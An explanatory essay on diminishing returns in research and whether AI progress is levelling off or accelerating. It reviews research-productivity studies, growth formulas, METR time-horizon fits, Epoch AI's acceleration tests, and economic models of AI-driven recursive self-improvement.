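*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger list, of 54,079 innovations up to 1999 that language models picked out from Wikipedia. In the United States, innovations per head rose steadily for two centuries, with no peak in 1916. They stagnated in Britain after the First Industrial Revolution and fell in Germany and France after the Second World War. Wikipedia's editors may write more about recent inventions than about old ones, which would bias this list too.

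Buera and colleagues also found that over the last three centuries one or two countries, with less than a tenth of the world's people, produced half of all innovations. This is a serious problem for Huebner's main series, because his worldwide rate falls when population grows quickly in countries that produce few inventions, even if inventors everywhere else are as productive as before.

### Eighteen times the research

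Economists usually measure the difficulty of invention by comparing progress with the effort behind it. In the best-known study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from

growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort as spending on research and development divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, though some of it went on equipment. For Moore's law, the paper adds up the semiconductor research of about 40 chipmakers and equipment suppliers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts kept growing at a steady rate, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8% a year.

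The estimated increase in research effort depends on which spending is counted towards Moore's law. In their working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate increases from 8-fold, when they count only the part of each firm's research that its patents tie to semiconductors, to 352-fold, when they count only Intel and AMD. The highest figure means little, because Intel was a young firm with 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, and its budget would have grown sharply even if chips had been no harder to improve.

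The table gives their results for other fields. For diseases, they measure progress by years of life saved and effort by the number of publications or clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Heart disease, by publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold |
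| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Cancer, by publications | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |

Almost all of the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the American economy comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards, a reversal that the overall figures don't show. In 1985 each clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006.

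Bloom and colleagues then studied thousands of listed American companies, measuring the results of research by growth in sales, staff or market value. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. This is weaker evidence than the case studies, since young companies often grow quickly for reasons unrelated to research and slow down as they mature. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to companies in Germany and China. According to Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, the amount of research needed for a given percentage of growth rose there too.

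One reason for falling productivity may be the time it takes to learn what others already know. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors were filing their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams than before. If each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, its members will start later and specialise more.

### Objections to the measure

The physicist Richard Jones thinks diminishing returns are plausible but calls this attempt to measure them "so crude as to be pretty much worthless". In *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he points to the long and variable delay between research and results. The research behind Lynparza, a drug for ovarian cancer, appeared in 2005. Regulators approved the drug in December 2014, so it could not affect five-year survival rates until about 2020. Dividing a year's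 lives saved by that year's publications therefore compares the results of old research with the amount of new research. When research is growing fast, this makes it look less productive than it is.

He also objects to how the economists define an idea. Ideas differ enormously in value, and the economists avoid that problem by defining an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues admit that the definition is convenient and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

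Whether invention seems to be getting harder can depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. According to Clancy, research effort on American corn stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 to about 150. Progress was therefore as easy in 2008 as in 1980 when measured in bushels, but harder when measured in percentages, because growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0%. The percentage is the right measure for judging exponential forecasts, since they assume that it stays constant.

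Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Breeding faster horses gets harder, for example, but cars can replace horses. The figures for medicine and the whole economy weaken this objection, because they include such replacements and still show falling research productivity. But productivity statistics are an imperfect measure of technology. Clancy cites work that attributes part of the American slowdown since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving less often between regions.

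The Moore's law result has a similar weakness. Chipmakers also spent research money on saving energy and on other features, so comparing all of that spending with transistor counts overstates how much harder the counts became to raise. This affects the estimated size of the fall in research productivity more than its direction. Even the narrowest estimate is an 8-fold fall, and Clancy finds few exceptions to the general result across many measures.

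### What harder research does to growth

Rising difficulty fits into a formula that Whitfill and colleagues also used for AI algorithms. Write A for the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and S for research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c·S^λ·A^(−β),

where c is a constant. As before, λ (lambda) shows how much extra effort helps and β (beta) how quickly research gets harder. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep up exponential growth for ever. If β is above zero, the outcome depends on what happens to effort.

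**Effort grows exponentially.** Suppose S grows at a steady rate n. As with AI algorithms, A can keep growing at a constant rate g only if λ·n = β·g, or

g = λ·n/β.

If the technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of improving it rises faster than research effort, and growth slows. The opposite happens if it grows more slowly, so growth settles at an exponential rate.

Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over 43 years, a continuous growth rate of 6.7% a year. Doubling every two years corresponds to a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. If λ is 1, β = 6.7/34.7 ≈ 0.19, so each doubling of transistors multiplied the effort needed to keep up the pace by 2^0.19, an increase of about 14%. Over 21.5 doublings, these increases compound to the 18-fold rise.

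By this measure, chips were fairly easy to keep improving. Research productivity fell quickly because the technology advanced quickly. Across the economy, research effort grew by 4.3% a year. If productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, β was nearly 3, and each doubling of productivity required about eight times the effort. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation*, an essay on the same study, states the general point in its title.

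**Effort stays constant.** The formula then gives

A(t) = A₀·(1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β),

where A₀ is the starting level and g₀ the starting growth rate. The growth rate itself falls as g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t). It gets ever closer to zero, but A still passes any level eventually.

According to the formula, if chipmakers had kept their effort at its 1971 level, the doubling time for transistor counts would have lengthened to four years by 1986 and almost eight by 2014. The total increase would have been about 1,100-fold instead of 3 million-fold, and the chips of 2014 would have resembled those the industry actually made in about 1991. Corn yields follow the same formula with β equal to 1, which makes their growth a straight line. Starting from 1.5% a year, the formula predicts annual growth of 1.06% after 28 years, close to the recorded 1.0%.

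**Effort shrinks.** If S falls exponentially at rate δ (delta), all future research adds up to a finite amount, and A approaches a ceiling:

A₀·(1 + β·g₀/(λ·δ))^(1/β).

If λ is 1 and research effort falls by 5% a year, all future research will add up to only 20 years of research at the starting level. The technology can therefore get no further than 20 years of constant effort would have taken it. If a government instead halves its research budget once and then keeps it steady, progress slows but has no ceiling.

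The table applies the chip figures to all three cases, starting from a level of 1.

| Years elapsed | Effort grows 6.7% a year | Effort stays constant | Effort falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 14 | 9 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 81 | 24 |
| 40 | 1 million | 840 | 53 |
| 60 | 1.1 billion | 4,200 | 70 |
| Ceiling | None | None | 81 |

Research gets harder at the same rate in every column, so diminishing returns alone cannot explain a plateau. On a logarithmic chart, though, the curve for constant effort steadily flattens, and a forecaster could easily mistake it for an S-curve in its early decades.

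A hard limit adds a term to the formula, such as the 1 − A/K of the logistic curve, which stops growth near the ceiling K however much anyone spends. Richard Jones gives the example of the steam engine, whose efficiency rose exponentially from about 1750 to 1850 and then more slowly, because the laws of thermodynamics set a maximum.

### Why complicated designs improve slowly

The formula doesn't explain why research gets harder. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer, Sidney Redner and Jessika Trancik (2011) offered an explanation in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*. In their model, a product has many components, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a component at random and redesigns it, which forces changes in the components that depend on it. Let d be the number of components that change, including the first. Each of them gets a new random cost, and the engineer keeps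 the new design only if their total cost falls.

Improvements come easily at first, since almost any change helps. Later, all d components have to turn out cheap at the same time. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of this is proportional to a^d, where a is the current cost as a share of the original. A successful change lowers the cost by an amount proportional to a. With m as the number of attempts, the average progress is therefore

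da/dm ∝ −a·a^d, which gives a ∝ m^(−1/d) in the long run.

Halving a product's cost takes 2^d times as many attempts, where d is the number of components that have to change together. If each component can change without affecting the others, d is 1 and the number of attempts has to double. If three components change together, it has to rise 8-fold, and with ten, 1,024-fold. When some components have more connections than others, the ones that are hardest to change on their own eventually determine how fast the whole product improves.

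If A is 1/a, the model becomes the research formula with β equal to d and λ equal to 1, so it has the same three outcomes. If engineers make 6% more attempts each year and d is 3, costs eventually fall by about 2% a year. If they make the same number every year, costs keep falling, but by a smaller percentage each year. The model leaves out the cost of materials, which would set a floor on the cost of a real product.

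The simplest version does not fit chips, because d can't be less than 1 and β for chips was only 0.19. One possible reason is that better software let each researcher try many more designs, so attempts grew much faster than spending. The full model also allows very low costs to be more common, which makes β smaller.

Fink and Reeves (2019) reached a related conclusion in *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?* using a different model, in which people make products by combining components they have acquired. In this model, the complexity of a field's products fixes part of its rate of innovation, and people's choices can change the rest. This would help explain why some fields advance much faster than others despite similar efforts.

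### How long can research effort keep growing?

Research's share of a country's income cannot rise forever, and once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only about as fast as the population. If their number grew by 0.5% a year, with β as estimated above, transistor counts would double about every 27 years and economy-wide productivity would grow by less than 0.2% a year. Growth would still be exponential, but much too slow to meet the forecasts that Moore's law inspired. If the population stayed constant, growth would keep slowing, and if the population shrank, transistor counts and productivity could approach a ceiling.

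Research effort can still grow, however. One or two countries have produced half of the world's innovations, so many people who could do research probably don't yet have the chance. AI systems might also supply some of the effort, in which case S would rise with A instead of depending on population.

Some economists expect an S-curve. Menegat (2024), in *Energy, urbanization, and complexity*, builds on the idea of declining returns to complexity to argue that capitalist economies have gone through one long S-shaped wave of innovation over the past two centuries. He also argues that a technology can spread only if a society has the right kind of energy to run it. An energy shortage could therefore act as a hard limit, which declining returns alone do not provide.

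Productivity growth has already slowed in rich countries. Soft Machines puts it at 2.9% a year in 1970 and about 1.2% when Jones was writing. He doesn't take this as proof that technology is nearing a general ceiling. When steam engines approached their maximum efficiency, electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine took over as sources of growth. He thinks growth now depends on whether enough new technologies are at an early stage, and he thought solar power might be one of them.

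## Is AI progress already levelling off?

The evidence up to November 2026 does not show AI progress levelling off. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already peaked. Their curve implied a ceiling of a little under four hours. Within three months, METR estimated a new system's time horizon at no less than sixteen hours. Results in programming and mathematics have improved faster since 2024 than before. However, METR is running short of tasks that the best systems can't do, and AI systems are much less reliable on real research work than on tests.

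### An S-curve that peaked in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reanalysed the 15 systems that METR counted as the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the logistic curve

h = K·σ(a·d + b), where σ(x) = e^x / (1 + e^x).

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and K is the ceiling, while a and b determine the curve's steepness and inflection point. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

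The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR estimated at the time that the longest time horizon was 92 minutes in April 2025, for OpenAI's o3, and 137 minutes in August, for GPT-5. A curve through both would have been at about 110 minutes at the inflection point in early June, which puts the ceiling at a little under four hours.

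Ge and colleagues present this plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and accept that exponential growth may continue. They gave a later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, a bolder title, which includes the claim that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". In the abstract, however, they still say that they are not making a rigorous forecast, and they call for better ways to evaluate such forecasts.

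### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

The paper's second model tries to explain why growth would stop. It splits the horizon of a system into two parts:

h = c₁·B(d)·(1 + c₂·R(d)).

B is base ability, which comes mainly from training on large amounts of data. R is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in writing before answering, and is zero for systems without it. OpenAI began to train reasoning explicitly with o1-preview in September 2024. B and R each follow their own S-curve, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

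Because the two parts multiply, growth in one can make up for a slowdown in the other. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for k technologies whose inflection points lie a distance s apart, with s at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − s)·σ(x − 2s)·…·σ(x − ks).

Before the first inflection point, each of the k factors grows at a rate of 1, so their product f grows like e^(kx). Each time a factor levels off, f's growth rate falls by about 1. After the last inflection point, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

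Suppose an AI system depends on three technologies that each improve by 50% a year, so that its overall ability grows 3.4-fold a year. Growth falls to 2.25-fold a year when the first technology levels off, falls to 1.5-fold when the second does, and stops when the third does.

In the theorem, the percentage growth rate can only fall, but METR found faster growth after 2024. The fitted model can produce that acceleration because the bracket in its formula begins with "1 +". The bracket stays at about 1 while reasoning is negligible, and starts to grow as well once reasoning improves.

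The plateau comes from assuming that there is a last technology. Growth can continue if developers keep finding new technologies of similar importance. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that, under their model, continued growth depends on another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and they leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one will arrive.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

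The choice of error measure also matters. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two error counts equally for a weak system and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising the squared error in minutes, which gives the strongest systems nearly all the weight.

A logistic curve with the June 2025 inflection point and a ceiling just under four hours can pass through the 40-minute horizon METR gave OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). Extended back to March 2023, that curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 16 seconds, which is too low by a factor of 15, since METR's estimate was about four minutes. If errors are measured in minutes, this miss adds only about 14 to the sum of squared errors, while missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds about 190. If they are measured in logarithms, the squared error for GPT-4 is roughly 800 times the one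 for GPT-5.

An S-curve can therefore fit the last few systems closely when the error is measured in minutes, yet fit the earlier ones badly. Recent systems may deserve more weight in a forecast, but a fit that depends on so few of them gives little evidence of where the ceiling is.

The paper compares five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The last column gives its square root, a typical error.

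| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in logarithms | 340 | 18 |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 |

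The single S-curve has the best score, but it is the only curve that was fitted to optimise that score. Ge and colleagues warn that the scores are not directly comparable for this reason, and because their models have more adjustable constants and nobody tested any of the curves on new data. The model with two exponentials, in the bottom row, shows how misleading the scores can be. With c₂ close to zero, it becomes METR's single exponential, so it could have matched METR's score. It scored more than eight times worse because its fit was optimised for something else.

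### How later systems broke through the ceiling

The ceiling was in doubt before the paper came out. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is not among the 15 systems. METR first estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, which is above the ceiling, although the 95% confidence interval started at 1 hour 49 minutes.

Later systems gave clearer evidence of continued progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

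These later estimates use the larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes. Raising the single S-curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at just under six hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 still extends slightly below that, but the whole interval for Mythos Preview lies above it, so the plateau that the curve predicted was wrong.

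METR's long-run exponential was also too low, though by less. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025, a doubling time of seven months gives about eight hours in April 2026. The two-part model follows that exponential until July, so it was too low as well. It predicted a plateau in the second half of 2026. METR's November update still found exponential growth on some abilities, which is evidence against that plateau too. But it is early to judge, only five months after the predicted inflection point.

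None of this rules out a later plateau. An S-curve with a higher ceiling could still fit the new data, and early data cannot show which ceiling is right. For example, with a doubling time of four months, raising the ceiling from four hours to 64 hours would delay the inflection point by only 16 months.

### Evidence that progress sped up

Ge and colleagues judged each curve by how well it matched the data they had fitted it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a stricter test. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff date and checked the predictions against later results. Then they moved the cutoff forward by one result and repeated the test. They ranked the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each cutoff.

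They did this for four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks.

On the first three measures, progress since 2023 had accelerated. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upward predicted almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

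WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Systems get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them specifically to work under these limits. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

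None of Epoch's eight candidate curves was an S-curve. The smooth ones could only run straight or bend upward, so a slowdown could have appeared only as a shallower second line in the candidates made of two lines. The researchers also knew from hindsight that the arrival of reasoning models was a good place to split the data. The study is strong evidence that progress had not slowed by early 2026, but weak evidence about how long the faster trend will last. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both attribute the recent gains to reasoning models, but they disagree about whether that source of growth is about to run out.

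In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes models the company has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace.

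METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Either could exaggerate the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the case.

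### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Many charts of AI test scores flatten at the top simply because no system can score more than 100%. In a common statistical model of test results, which Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(a·(θ − b)),

where θ (theta) is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the question and a how sharply success depends on the difference. If ability rises by the same amount every year, the score on questions of equal difficulty follows a logistic curve. With a equal to 1 and ability rising by one unit a year, for example, the scores might be 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The last few gains look like the approach to a plateau, although ability is rising as fast as ever.

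When a test becomes too easy for AI systems, researchers write a harder one, but scores on the two tests are not comparable, so they don't form a long trend that can be extended. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with a way around this problem, which is to measure tasks by how long they take people, putting easy and hard tasks on one scale. The scale has no upper limit in principle, but to use it METR needs tasks that the best systems often fail.

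By February 2026, even the enlarged set was "nearly saturated", according to a progress report by METR (2026). Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, as Metavert notes. When a system solves some of the hardest tasks, METR can't tell how much harder tasks must be before the system usually fails, so the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

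Changing the tasks can also change the trend. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 to 89 days for the same systems. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulties.

The choice of statistical method matters less. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%, far too little to bring Mythos Preview back under Ge's ceiling.

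### Are all minutes equal?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human working time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve, f, that is the same for every system:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α (alpha) is the system's ability, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get harder. The curve f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It turned out to be almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

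The new formula was better than the old one at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. It mainly changed the estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, around the time of GPT-4, and barely changed those for the strongest systems. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability (α) directly, on a suitably stretched scale, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. So the steep trend in METR's chart does not come from the flat part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

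Their result matters more for the future. The longest tasks they had took people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how f behaves beyond that. If f is flat again between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement in AI would greatly lengthen the horizon. If f is steep there, the horizon would seem to stall even while AI kept improving at its old rate.

Errors in the human times are another source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Errors like these hardly affect the doubling time, but it could be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making the horizons of recent systems too low compared with those of older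 ones.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which each step is an equal gain in ability, as each degree Celsius is an equal rise in temperature. Such a scale is needed to say that AI is improving exponentially or "hitting the wall". The same systems show exponential growth when plotted by time horizon and a straight line when plotted by its logarithm, and neither is the true measure of ability.

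Dependence on the choice of scale weakens claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down more than claims that it has stopped. If new systems were no better than old ones, every scale that ranks them correctly would show a flat line. Stretching or compressing such a scale can change how large the rise from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview looks, but cannot turn it into a plateau.

### Test results and real work

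METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work, as METR itself acknowledges. A computer scores them, they don't require working with other people, few limit the resources a system can use, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these differences, the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He also criticises METR for using a small, biased sample of its peers to measure how long the tasks take people.

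In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the test trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own researchers. He puts the horizon at 80% success at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Projections from test scores give horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

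Naam bases these projections on a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon he reports from METR's own chart is Mythos Preview's four hours, 15 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap may also arise because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that the gap is larger than tenfold.

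A constant 33-fold gap would delay the trend by about five doublings, or 20 months at a doubling time of four months, without changing its growth rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the test trend predicts.

OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, also gives success rates for longer tasks, and those rates rose quickly. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The last two are rough calculations that apply METR's logistic formula to those estimates, assuming typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks.

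| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, close to the pace on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. The two differ because success now falls off less steeply as tasks get longer. OpenAI's systems became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more dependable on short ones. The 80% row is less certain because it extends the formula far below the two-hour tasks it comes from, although it agrees with Naam's figure of 16 minutes. Progress this year has been slow for people who need dependable help and fast for those who can check the results and discard the failures.

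Company data can mislead because researchers choose which tasks to give the AI, whereas METR uses a fixed set. Success rates will understate improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the systems improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit the systems. Success also varies with the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

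METR has also begun to test less structured work. In one task from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the contrast with programming to reinforcement learning, which is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Another of METR's new measures, the expenditure horizon, has no maximum score. It is the budget at which an AI system and human experts would achieve the same improvement, and the AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 there for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for six AI systems. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made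 no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%. Contestants had cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two before the AI systems started, so the easy improvements were already gone.

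## Would diminishing returns stop AI from speeding up its own development?

Diminishing returns alone would not stop AI from speeding up its own development. Better AI adds research effort, but each advance makes the next one harder. Progress keeps accelerating if effort grows faster than difficulty. Otherwise, AI still helps, but the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Economists who studied this feedback in 2026 mostly found it too weak to keep progress accelerating. The main evidence against their conclusion is METR's finding that the pace of improvement at Anthropic nearly doubled.

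### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil with an article in *Technology Review* called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that nobody can write the software for a machine as intelligent as a person without a scientific understanding of the mind, which doesn't grow exponentially. The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". They thought human-level AI was possible, but not by Kurzweil's date of 2045.

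Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design is simpler than it looks. The genome that encodes it compresses to only about 50 million bytes, and the brain repeats the same structures many times. He also pointed out that software can improve faster than hardware. One planning problem would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Processors had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times faster.

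His first argument is weak, because a short design can still be very hard to find. The second relies on a favourable example. Developers later built language models without first working out how the brain handles language, so the brake on neuroscience mattered less than Allen and Greaves expected. But AI research may have its own brake, represented in the formula for research productivity by β, which measures how quickly each advance makes the next one harder.

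### When effort outgrows difficulty

The formula was

growth rate of A = c·S^λ·A^(−β),

where A is the level of the technology, S the research effort and λ the effect of extra effort. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and

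growth rate of A = c′·A^(λ−β),

with c′ another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β equal to 1, that factor is 0.87 when λ is 1.2 and 1.15 when λ is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings completed | Years if λ = 1.2 | Years if λ = 1.0 | Years if λ = 0.8 |
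|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| Infinitely many | 7.7 | Never | Never |

When λ is 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, so some limit outside the formula has to end it within 7.7 years. When λ is 0.8, progress gets steadily slower but never reaches a ceiling. β is the same in all three columns, so answering the question takes evidence of how much extra effort achieves, as well as evidence that AI ideas are getting harder to find.

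Researchers often combine the two constants in a ratio, r = λ/β, with 1 as the threshold. If effort has grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the effort. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5 for transistors and about 0.35 for the American economy. Transistor counts did not show runaway growth because more transistors did not automatically supply more chip designers.

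### The computing power that experiments need

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, which takes computing power that a larger number of researchers does not provide. Let L be research labour and E the computing power for experiments:

growth rate of A = c·L^a·E^b·A^(−β).

If the number of chips is fixed, only L grows with A, and the condition for acceleration becomes a > β. Suppose a and b are both 0.6 and β is 1. Then a and b add up to 1.2, as in the runaway case above, but each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last because a is less than β.

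Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that the company's Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That puts b, the exponent on compute, at about 0.7. If ten times as much labour and compute together made research ten times faster, a, the exponent on labour, would be 0.3, and ten times the labour alone would only double the pace.

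Better algorithms might ease this shortage, since they also let the same chips run more experiments of a given size. If the computing power needed for an experiment fell in proportion to A, the condition would again be a + b > β. But developers can test some ideas only on models about as large as the newest ones, and reducing the computing power that small models need wouldn't help with those.

The formula also assumes that labour can always make up for some missing computing power. If the two inputs are strong complements, like cooks and ovens, extra labour eventually achieves nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure this with data from four AI companies. It found that labour could readily replace computing power under one version of its model, but not under a version that accounted for the growing size of leading AI models.

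### How strong is the feedback?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), by nine economists, is the most general treatment of this question so far. It represents AI development as a diagram in which arrows connect the inputs and outputs of research. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities of the arrows in a loop gives the loop's strength.

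Suppose, with invented numbers, that making AI 1% better adds 0.8% to research labour, that 1% more labour adds 0.5% to the flow of new ideas, and that 1% more ideas makes AI 0.5% better. Multiplying 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.2, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If the product were above 1, each round would be larger than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that today's feedback loops are too weak for acceleration to sustain itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

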